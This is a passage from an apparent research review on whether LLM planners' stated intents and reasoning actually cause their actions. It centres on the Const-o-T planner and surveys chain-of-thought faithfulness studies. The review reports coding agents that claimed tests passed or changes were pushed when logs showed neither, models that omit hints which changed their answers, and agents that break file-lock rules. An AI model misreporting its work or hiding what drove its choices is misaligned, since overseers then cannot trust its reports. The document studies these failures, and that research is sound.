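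Gemini's plans mentioned the winning condition in 58.5% of cases, compared with at most 3.1% for the other models. Turns with plans that mentioned it gained 5.2 territories on average, compared with 4.1 for other turns. This doesn't show that mentioning the winning condition improved play, because most of those turns belonged to Gemini, which may have been stronger for other reasons. Gemini's plans also mentioned it more often as Gemini got closer to winning.

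Ekne then separated planning from execution. Four models wrote plans, with GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.1, and the faster and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash carried out all of them. Claude's plans won 10 games, Gemini's and GPT-5.5's won 8 each, and Kimi's won 6. If the planners were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur about 82% of the time. Moderate differences could still exist, since an average planner would win 8 of the 32 games, plus or minus about 5 by chance. But the large gap in the first tournament probably came more from how the models carried out their turns than from the plans they wrote.

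In Ekne's tournament, a good plan helped little if the model ran out of time or stopped attacking too soon. Const-o-T's main Risk scores cover only the opening placement, before either problem can arise, so a 0.03 lead in EMD is almost no indication of who would win the game.

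## Do the stated intent and constraint drive the plan?

In Risk, the constraint drives the plan because a program rejects placements that break it. Nobody has shown that the intent also drives the plan. Alrashedy and colleagues did not test whether changing an intent changes the constraint or the placement. Experiments on other systems that write reasons before acting give mixed results.

### Three causal links

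According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it names all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the model's decision. An intent-constraint pair suggests a particular chain of causes:

what moved the model → intent → constraint → action

For example, the intent might be "Hold Red_B in strength, so that Red is a secure base with a route into Purple" and the constraint "Place 7 troops on Red_B". Each arrow is a separate claim, which an experimenter can test by changing the item on its left and observing the item on its right.

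- **From what moved the model to the intent.** If the route into Purple mattered to the model, then deleting that route from the map should change the stated purpose.
- **From intent to constraint.** If the model had written a different purpose, it should have gone on to write a different constraint.
- **From constraint to action.** If the constraint had named Red_C, the troops should have gone to Red_C.

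The checker never reads the intent, so it ensures only that the action follows the constraint, and only when the planner avoids its fallback. A loose constraint leaves much of the choice of action unexplained, because the score and the model's unstated preference determine which permitted action the planner takes.

The other two links matter to different people. Someone who wants to know why the model chose Red_B needs the stated intent to accurately describe the reason. The intent could be accurate without causing anything, if a preference for the route into Purple produced both the intent and the constraint. Someone trying to steer the planner by rewriting the intent needs the constraint to depend on it, whether or not the original intent was accurate.

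### Reasoning run by a solver

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) made a similar claim two years before Const-o-T. In its method, a language model translates a question into a program, with sub-questions in plain language between the lines of code. A deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, then runs the code to get the answer, so the answer can't depart from the written steps, although it can in ordinary chain of thought.

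*Logic-LM* (2023) does the same for logic puzzles. It describes the reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is necessary for the answer to be right, but not for the solver's part of the reasoning to be faithful. If a model misreads the problem about cartons and writes 10 × 12 − 240, the solver returns −120, and the program is still a faithful account of where that number came from.

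Neither method shows why the model wrote that program. A model might have memorized the answer to a well-known puzzle and written code that reaches it, and the solver would still run the code. The interpreter skips the plain-language sub-questions, so they have the same status as intents in Const-o-T. They may have helped the model write the code, but the solver's output can't show that they did.

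Const-o-T's guarantee is also weaker than a solver's, because a constraint may permit many actions, whereas a program completely determines its answer. For design code and arithmetic, a language model also does part of the checking.

### Removing intents and constraints

Alrashedy and colleagues removed parts of Const-o-T and measured the effect on 200 Risk examples with GPT-4.1. Lower scores are better.

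| Version | EMD |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.51 |
| No intents | 0.53 |
| No constraints | 0.52 |
| No final check | 0.53 |
| Neither intents nor constraints | 0.79 |

Removing either the intent or the constraint alone makes almost no difference to the score, but removing both lowers it sharply, to near the 0.76 that plain tree search got on the full collection.

One explanation is that the intent and the constraint carry the same information. The intent "Hold Red_B in strength" already identifies the territory, so the constraint "Place 7 troops on Red_B" adds little. The overlap is clearer in the arithmetic prompt, where the sample intent is to calculate the white fibre, "which is half as much as blue fiber", and the constraint is the equation that divides the blue fibre by two.

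Another explanation is that enforcement adds little once the intent is in the prompt, because the intent already leads the model to propose suitable placements and the filter rarely has anything to reject. The gain from hard enforcement in the first version of the paper is some evidence against this, although the extra attempts may explain part of that gain.

The figures can't separate these explanations because the model reads the constraint as text when proposing actions and the program also uses it as a filter, so removing the constraint removes both effects. A better comparison would keep the constraint in the prompt and turn off only the filter. Another would remove territory names from the intents to test whether the constraints then became essential.

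It is also unclear what the reduced versions did. The constraints set the number of search rounds and support actions in the final check, so without them the planner would run no rounds and keep no actions unless the researchers changed other parts too. They don't describe any such changes.

The small differences may be chance. If individual scores vary as much as they did in the main experiment, an average over 200 examples has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than any gap among the first four rows. All versions planned from the same examples, so a paired analysis might be more precise, but Alrashedy and colleagues don't report one. The jump to 0.79 is too large to dismiss as chance.

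They nevertheless conclude that the main gains come from restricting the action space during search. The table gives little support for this. If the restriction produced most of the gain, removing the constraints should have reduced performance by far more than 0.01.

Intents may still influence the plan even though removing them has only a small effect on EMD, which measures how good the placement is. An intent could change which territory the model picks, bringing the plan closer to the player's in some cases and further from it in others, with little change on average.

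### Giving the planner wrong troop numbers

Alrashedy and colleagues also took 100 Risk examples, chose 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the constraints at random, and had a language model replace the troop number in each with a wrong one. The plans got gradually worse as the share of wrong numbers rose.

This is evidence that the constraint influences the plan. If the planner had ignored the numbers in the constraints, changing them would have made no difference. But the experiment doesn't show how strong the influence is, because we would expect a gentle decline even if the planner followed every wrong number. Suppose a plan should put 7 troops on each of two neighbouring territories, and an altered constraint moves 2 troops from one to the other. The EMD rises by 2/14, or 0.14. With 30% of constraints altered, a two-step plan contains 0.6 altered constraints on average, so the average EMD would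 rise by only about 0.09.

The researchers present the gradual decline as robustness to errors in extraction. A planner that recovers the right number from the player's paragraph despite a wrong constraint is useful when the constraint is a mistake, but it would also override a constraint that the user had deliberately changed, which would reduce the user's control. The researchers could have measured this directly by counting how often the final placement matched the altered number.

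The experiment didn't change the intents, so we can't learn anything about them from it. It didn't change the territories either. An intent such as "Hold Red_B in strength" fits 5 troops about as well as 7, so most of the corrupted pairs would still have looked coherent to a reader.

### Reasons written with the choice

The published prompt for Risk has the model write the intent, the constraint and the exact placement in a single pass. It defines the intent as "why the troop is being placed in that country", which implies that the country has already been chosen and needs a justification.

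The model writes the intent first, so the intent's words can affect the constraint. But the model has processed the whole paragraph and the map before it writes the intent, and it may favour Red_B by then.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this can happen with ordinary reasoning. Simple probes, which look for a direction in the model's internal activations, could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model change its answer. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it, and sometimes gave true premises that didn't support it. In Risk, the equivalent would be a model that settles on Red_C and then invents a threat from Yellow.

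An intent written after such a commitment could still be accurate, but it would come too late to cause the choice.

The intent may also affect the plan directly, not only through the constraint. In Alrashedy and colleagues' pseudocode, the model receives both the intent and the constraint when it proposes actions, although their text leaves out the intent. If the program follows the pseudocode, the wording of the intent could influence which placements the model proposes during the search.

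### The missing swap test

The direct way to test this is to change one half of a pair and keep the other. For example, we can replace the first intent of the player who wanted Red with "Open a route from Red into Yellow." Only Red_C has such a route, so a model that acts on the new intent should choose Red_C instead of Red_B. The new intent doesn't name a territory, so the model can't just copy the name.

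The result depends on when the experimenter makes the swap:

| Edit | If the intent drives the plan | If the intent only describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the intent, then let the model write the constraint | The constraint changes to Red_C | The constraint stays at Red_B |
| Swap the intent in a finished pair with a loose constraint, such as "Place troops on Red" | Placements move towards Red_C | Placements stay the same |
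| Swap the intent in a finished pair with an exact constraint | No change | No change |

Editing only finished intent-constraint pairs from Risk would probably have no effect, because most constraints there are exact and the checker blocks everything else. That result would show that the checker works, but not whether the intent had shaped the constraint.

The reverse experiment keeps the intent and changes the constraint. In Risk, the troops should follow the new constraint under either hypothesis, and any that didn't would reveal a leak such as the fallback. The test would be more informative in arithmetic. A robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white needs three bolts in total. If the experimenter changed the constraint to twice as much white as blue, a planner that followed it would answer six. An answer of three would mean the model had used the intent or the question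 instead, and it would take another edit to tell which.

Both versions need a control that rewords the intent without changing its meaning, since any change of wording can shift a model's output. Even a clear positive result would show only that the model uses a purpose that appears in its text, not that the purpose it would have written by itself was its reason. To test the second claim, the experimenter would have to change the supposed cause, such as the route into Purple, and check whether the intent and the placement change together.

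*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) uses a very similar design on a robot controller that writes reasoning before it moves. In one condition, the researchers replace object names in the reasoning and leave the instruction intact. In another, they replace the names in the instruction and let the controller write new reasoning. In a third, they give a wrong instruction but inject reasoning that still names the original goal. One set of ten tasks shares a scene where every goal is possible, so in the third condition the injected reasoning is the only clue to the right goal. Of the seven ways they corrupted the reasoning, swapping object names did the most damage. The reasoning therefore affects this robot's actions, at least when it names the wrong object.

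### Editing checklists, queries and traces

This kind of test goes back to Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They added mistakes to a model's chain of thought, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

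Free-form reasoning is hard to edit cleanly because it repeats itself and changing one sentence may not imply a definite new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using structured outputs, which makes it the closest study to a test of intent-constraint pairs. In its tasks, a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision. In chemistry marking, for instance, the model marks each rubric item true or false and the weighted items add up to the grade, so flipping an item implies exactly one new grade.

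They tested 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters. For each answer, they checked whether the decision followed from the structure the model had written. They then edited the structure, asked again, and checked whether the new decision followed from the edited version. These are averages over the 12 models:

| Task | Structure edited | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
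|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking claims against a table | Query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Execution trace | 46% | 23% |

Measuring only unedited answers therefore overstates how far the structure controls the decision. But the right-hand column is bound to be lower, because it requires the model to be consistent both before and after the edit. A model that always used the rubric but added it up correctly 80% of the time would do this in only 64% of cases.

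Somov and colleagues addressed this by having a program do the calculation. The model only had to give the program the structure, and the program's result counted as the decision. In most cases the gap between the two columns fell below 3 percentage points. Some small models still had trouble, and one had a gap of 26 points on the chemistry rubrics.

Arithmetic errors can't be the full explanation, because the largest model's predictions of program output matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. The model could read the code and the input, so it could work out the original answer without the trace. On this task, larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones when given edited traces, which makes sense if they are better at solving the problem directly.

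The same could happen with intents. The player's paragraph and the map are still in the prompt when the model writes the constraint, so a capable model may work out a placement from them regardless of the stated intent. By contrast, passing a rubric to a program resembles what Const-o-T does with constraints in Risk, where the decision has to go through the structure. The success of that arrangement supports enforcing the structure, but it doesn't show that the model formed its judgement by filling in the rubric.

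Edits that broke a correct structure generally changed the decision more reliably than edits that repaired a wrong one. This makes it harder to correct a plan by fixing its stated reasoning, because that requires the less reliable kind of edit.

Telling the model to trust the edited structure had mixed results. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest instruction raised consistency before and after edits from 52% to 63% on chemistry, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised consistency on chemistry to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left consistency after edits almost unchanged at 29%. A model can therefore get much better at a task without relying more on the structure it writes.

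Somov and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and used no proprietary models, so these percentages may not hold for current leading systems.

### Driving rationales

Some self-driving models write a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" and then produce a path for the car. The sentence gives a decision and a reason, but no program makes the car follow it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited these sentences in four models and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning, then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the car's cameras.

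In the table, 100% would mean the edit moved the path as much as blanking the cameras did. The last column shows how often the car ended up on the side named in its unedited sentence.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 187 of 202 |
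| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated decision, but replacing that decision with one from another scene hardly changed the path. Deleting the text had a much larger effect, so the path seems to depend more on having some text there than on the particular decision. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changing the decision did change the path, but the model's statements about left and right matched the path less than half the time.

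Agreement between a reason and an action is therefore poor evidence that the reason caused the action. The same applies to intent-constraint pairs, where a reader who sees "Hold Red_B in strength" next to "Place 7 troops on Red_B" sees only that the two agree. Removing intents is also a limited test, since AutoVLA would have looked highly dependent on its reasoning if Manalu and colleagues had only deleted that reasoning.

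The percentages may understate the link. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, whereas a nudge to the left moves a car only slightly, so even a model that followed every edited sentence might score low. The comparison of stated and actual directions also has a weakness, because it uses the car's final sideways position, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend may still finish to the right.

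ORION's path planner takes an internal signal as input instead of the written text, which also helps explain its result. The two Alpamayo models share a design, but Alpamayo-1.5 had extra reinforcement learning and responded more consistently to changes in meaning. Training may be able to strengthen the link between the written reasoning and the plan, though this is only one comparison.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the stated reason changes with the scene. They erased the object that a model had named, such as the stopped truck, from the camera images and ran three of the models again. The models no longer cited the missing object, but their new paths did not always match the manoeuvres they stated.

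Researchers need a way to test whether an object affects how a car should drive without relying on the model's account. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) count an object as an active cause if removing it would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A green light might qualify, but a parked car at the roadside would not. Across the models they tested, accuracy on questions about such causes had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in predicting paths, so a model that explains a scene well may still plan badly for it.

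### Does the action follow the reason or the conclusion?

Language-model agents that reason at length depend more clearly on what they write. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) created 396 pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When the agent was given 90% of the other decision's reasoning, its most likely action matched that reasoning 68.9% of the time, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning came from decisions with the same action. That much of the reasoning may already state the action, so the agent might only have copied it. But the agent also favoured the other decision's action when given only the first 10% of the reasoning.

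Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, edited particular statements within an agent's reasoning. The agent had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the agent reason about each, and swapped the reasoning between the two.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. It moved the file in 45 pairs when the same reasoning accompanied the history in which the file was unlocked, so it acted on the reasoning almost regardless of what its history showed. A newer Qwen model gave similar results on these pairs, but swapping the reasoning changed little when the lock had been switched once since the start.

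Mouseli and Moayedi then changed only the sentences in the reasoning that stated whether the file was locked. This altered the agent's move in just one pair. The lock was the reason for moving the file or leaving it, yet the agent followed the reasoning's conclusion even after the stated fact no longer supported it.

An intent often contains both a conclusion and a reason. In "Hold Red_C in strength, because it opens onto Yellow", the first half nearly specifies the troop placement and the second half justifies it. If Const-o-T behaves like the file agent, changing "Hold Red_C" would move the troops, but replacing the clause about Yellow with a false one would not. A swap test should therefore edit the two halves separately. If it swapped the whole intent, the change of territory could produce the entire effect, even if the stated reason had no influence on the plan.

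## Do other language-model agents do what they say they will?

When a language-model agent states its next move in a fixed format, it nearly always makes that move. It is less reliable at choosing a move that follows from its own reasoning, and at following a plan with many steps. The agents in these studies don't use intent-constraint pairs, but most write a reason or a plan before they act, so their failures suggest which parts of a pair are likely to be weak.

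### A poker player that departs from its own rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker at tables where every seat used the same model. In one version, the model wrote four lines before each action, giving its equity, the pot odds, a rule supplied by the prompt and its decision. Equity is the share of the pot that the model expects to win on average. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call, so calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167.

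In a hand that Wang published, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote:

| Line | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Since 0.42 is well above that, the rule requires a raise. The model called, and its written reason was that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. Its action matched its decision, but the decision did not follow from the rule and the numbers just above it. Calling may have been sensible, because the rule is crude, but the stated rule can't fully explain the call.

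Wang measured the link from decision to action separately from the link between reasoning and decision:

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicts the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Decision breaks the stated rule, share of all complete replies | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| Decision breaks the stated rule, share of interpretable errors | 33.4% | 8.4% |

A decision counts as an error here if it differs from the one the rule gives using the true equity, as calculated by simulation. Most of Haiku's other errors came from poor equity estimates, and the rest were close calls. DeepSeek seldom broke the rule, and just over half of its errors came from poor estimates. DeepSeek's figures cover only the 62% of its replies that included the decision line.

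The low figures in the first row depend on the explicit decision line. When a program inferred the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The program often picked the wrong action when a player mentioned two, as in writing that calling is possible but raising is better. With the decision line, Gemini's mismatch fell to 1.8%, so most of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the measuring program.

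When Haiku broke its rule, it acted more cautiously than the rule required 99.5% of the time. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare the numbers would err in both directions. The size of the errors supports this argument, since the stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising. But when the rule requires a raise, any other action is more cautious, so the imbalance also depends on how often the rule required one.

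Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these failures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The added instruction also required it to raise even with a weak-looking hand, so some of the improvement may come from a general push towards raising.

Const-o-T enforces the link from constraint to action, which was about 99% reliable in poker without enforcement. It doesn't check the link from intent to constraint, which resembles the one that failed more often in poker. A program could have caught the poker error by comparing 0.42 with 0.217, because the model wrote its reasons as numbers. A program could partly check an intent such as "Hold Red_C in strength, because it opens onto Yellow" in the same way if the model also had to list the connection it relied on. The program could look up whether Red_C leads to Yellow, although that would test only whether the reason is true.

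### Plans with many steps

In poker, the decision and the action are written a line apart. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whole plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* A model wrote a plan, then an agent using the same model received it in its prompt and chose actions one at a time. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every step that a program could score, in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

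The three models followed their plans in 12–45% of runs on household tasks, software repairs and one set of web tasks, and in 42–68% of runs on another set of web tasks. They followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of those with six or seven.

Some of that decline is expected, because a longer plan gives an agent more chances to deviate. An agent with an 85% chance of keeping to each step would complete a four-step plan in order 52% of the time and a seven-step plan 32% of the time. The observed fall is steeper. The scores are also rough, because the program's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.35, so it is often unclear whether an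 agent has followed a plan.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that control the order of execution, so the agent can't skip ahead. These programs are the closest parallel to an enforced constraint. The best one raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%, but only by trying several plans and choosing the best result. The program that carried out one fixed plan reached only 56%. For Qwen3.6, the fixed plan succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 54% when the agent only had a plan in its prompt. For Gemma 4, however, the fixed plan raised success from 15% to 52%.

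How much an agent gained from sticking to a fixed plan therefore depended heavily on the model. Const-o-T also works from a single list of constraints. Enforcing them makes the action match the plan, but it can't make up for a poor plan. On both ALFWorld and the software repairs, the best program for each model went beyond following a fixed plan by trying several plans or splitting the task into subgoals.

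### What coding agents plan, do and report

Agents also depart from their plans in ordinary use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They sorted the steps in the agent's stated plan, the log of what it did and its final report into six types, such as reading, editing and running commands, and then compared the three.

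They measured how far an agent departed from its plan as:

divergence = 1 − (longest sequence of steps found in both plan and log, in order) / (number of planned steps)

If an agent plans to read, edit and run, but reads, runs and edits, the longest shared sequence has two steps and the divergence is 1/3. Among the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, the average divergence was 0.36. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

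That percentage could be wrong in either direction. A language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose, and a hand check found that 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the text, so an agent might appear to abandon a step it never proposed. But the comparison uses only the type of action, so an agent that edited the wrong file would still count as carrying out a planned edit.

An agent can be right to abandon a step. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove code from agents that had strayed further from their plans. An agent that opens a file and discovers that the bug is elsewhere should change course, but a Const-o-T planner can't change course once its constraints are fixed. This matters little in the opening placement in Risk, where the player learns nothing new between placements, but it would matter in debugging.

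The agents' final reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log, which mainly reflects how short the reports were rather than evasion. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims, each of which could match at most one action. Four accurate claims would therefore cover only about 7% of the log.

Some of the claims were more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run, only searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but it had not run the push command.

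Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims by having a language model judge whether the log supported each one, and it rejected 35.3%. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, and the human reader 36%. Because agreement was so low (kappa = 0.185), they drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure, which is probably too low. Const-o-T relies on a language model to judge design code and arithmetic, and a judge this lenient would accept steps that break their constraints.

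The researchers also tested whether an agent's report is closer to its plan than to its actions when the two differ. Their index is the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run tests, then skips the tests but reports all three steps. Every reported step appears in the plan, but only two of the three appear in the log, so the index is +0.33.

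The index rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), partly because of how the index is defined. If every planned step appears in order in the log, any sequence the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the index can't be above zero. The sessions with the highest divergence are more informative, because their reports generally resembled the abandoned plan more than the log, and the definition doesn't force that result. The median index across all sessions was zero, so drift toward the plan is not a general feature of the reports.

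The same error could arise if an interface showed a Const-o-T user the original list of intents as a record of what the planner did. The program drops pairs that fail its tests and deletes actions that no constraint supports, so an intent might describe a placement that never happened. Building the record from the finished placements would avoid this.

### When does the decision settle?

A plan can also match the action because the model chose the action before writing the explanation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracked this in a maze drawn as text, where an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately.

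The model's preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could find where the text announced a choice in 753 decisions. In all but one, the preference had settled before that point, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activations. The probes placed the agent within one cell of its true location 96% of the time before reasoning, but only 61% of the time afterward. Yet the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better after reasoning. This suggests that reasoning improved the agent's choices without giving it a more accurate representation of the maze, though a probe shows only what information is present, not whether the agent uses it.

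The researchers asked the agent six questions about its surroundings at various points. Its preferred direction changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its answers was right. In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still went that way.

The text still influenced the agent's choice. The agent tended to follow reasoning transplanted from another decision. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent always switched if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7. It switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases.

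A model can therefore favour an action before it states one in its text, and later text can still change its choice. In Const-o-T, changing "Hold Red_B" to "Hold Red_C" would probably redirect even a model that had already settled on Red_B. But the sentences inserted in the maze named an action rather than a reason, so we can't infer from them what would happen if someone edited only the part of the intent after "because".

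How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal states. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before a second language model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became identifiable from DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS still showed a gap between the two, but a smaller one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty.

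Some of the visible hesitation was genuine. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost entirely in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the model's internal belief.

Smaller models also keep explaining after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found this to be the most common mismatch between internal and written answers in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the steps a model writes after committing to an answer have limited effect on that answer.

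If a player asks only to hold Red, a model might pick the territories easily and write the intents afterwards. The player who wanted to threaten Purple from two continents set a harder problem, because the model had to work through the map's connections. Its reasoning is more likely to matter in that case, though a short intent may leave most of it out.

### Reasons that go out of date

Const-o-T generates every intent-constraint pair before the search begins, so an intent may describe a situation that later changes. The file-moving agent that Mouseli and Moayedi studied had this problem. A background program sometimes locked or unlocked a file and reported which file it had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work out from the history which files it could safely move.

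A Qwen3-8B agent broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned before each action. Also keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt made little difference over eight turns but helped over sixteen.

Outdated notes could also cause mistakes. In 75 cases, the background program locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. When the agent kept its notes but did no new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With both notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases.

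In a separate test, the agent broke the rule in 49% of its attempts when it didn't reason. Placing a correct table of the current locks just before the command reduced this to 32%, while the agent's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. The reasoning apparently helped the agent connect the facts about the locks to the permitted actions.

In the opening placement in Risk, opponents don't move while the player places troops, so the pairs can't go out of date in this way, but they could during attacks. If a plan includes "Place 5 troops on Red_C to support the advance into Yellow" and the advance fails, the constraint still applies even though it no longer serves its purpose. This is worse than an outdated note because the planner can't ignore an enforced constraint. Writing new pairs after each important change would fix this, but it would require more calls to the model.

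### Auditing the reasons before acting

An agent can also check its reasons before acting on them. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose a system called SAVER that does this. The model writes several lines of reasoning that start in different ways, for example by listing its assumptions or its evidence. SAVER selects two that differ in structure and audits them for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions. It then repairs only the faulty steps and audits again, for up to ten rounds.

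In one example, an agent had to find an arena's seating capacity. It guessed 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged the guess as unjustified, and the repaired reasoning used the exact figure from a retrieved source.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, SAVER found no faults in 24.9% of a small Llama model's ordinary chains of thought. After auditing and repair, that share rose to 81.4%. The same auditing procedure guided the repairs and scored them, so the improvement partly shows that SAVER can produce reasoning that passes its own audit.

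Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it. A step can meet that definition without having produced the action. When they turned off the repairs, the share of reasoning without faults fell to 33.7%, but accuracy barely changed: the model answered 44.0% of questions correctly, compared with 43.7% for the full system. The faults may have been irrelevant to the answers, or the answers may not have depended on those steps.

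An audit could still catch an intent such as "Hold Red_C to block an attack from Yellow", since the map has no route from Yellow to Red_C. But if the model then replaced the false reason with a true one and left the seven troops where they were, it would have a better argument for the same placement. That would make it harder to notice that the original reason had nothing to do with the choice. To prevent this, the audit would also have to discard the constraint and have the model write a new one from the corrected intent.

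### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

An audit of what the model wrote can also miss a cause the model never mentioned. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the research on this problem to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. These features changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention them.

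In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested the same question by cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from having more text to process.

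Those experiments predate models trained to reason at length. Such models are more faithful than others but still far from perfect, according to research reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Their training is one possible explanation for the remaining unfaithfulness. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for correct final answers encourages reasoning that helps it reach them, but doesn't require that reasoning to be a valid derivation.

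Young describes a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues that planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted this rate better than the model's size did.

In a keyword search, Young found that the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Intents are part of the final answer, so someone reading only the intent-constraint pairs could miss an influence that appears plainly in the private reasoning.

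The percentages are uncertain because they depend on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer in three ways. A search for key phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the same search followed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a separate Claude judge gave 69.7%. One Qwen model ranked first under the panel method and seventh under the Claude judge.

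The largest disagreement was over hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion. The models nearly always mentioned these hints, but the Claude judge often concluded that the models had not presented them as reasons for their answers. Similarly, an intent such as "Hold Red as a secure base" may repeat a phrase from the player's paragraph without showing that the phrase influenced the placement.

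Changing the scoring method can also make an improvement disappear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not help on another. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) says that most studies score a whole response, which doesn't show what each step contributed. A test of intent-constraint pairs would have to score each pair separately.

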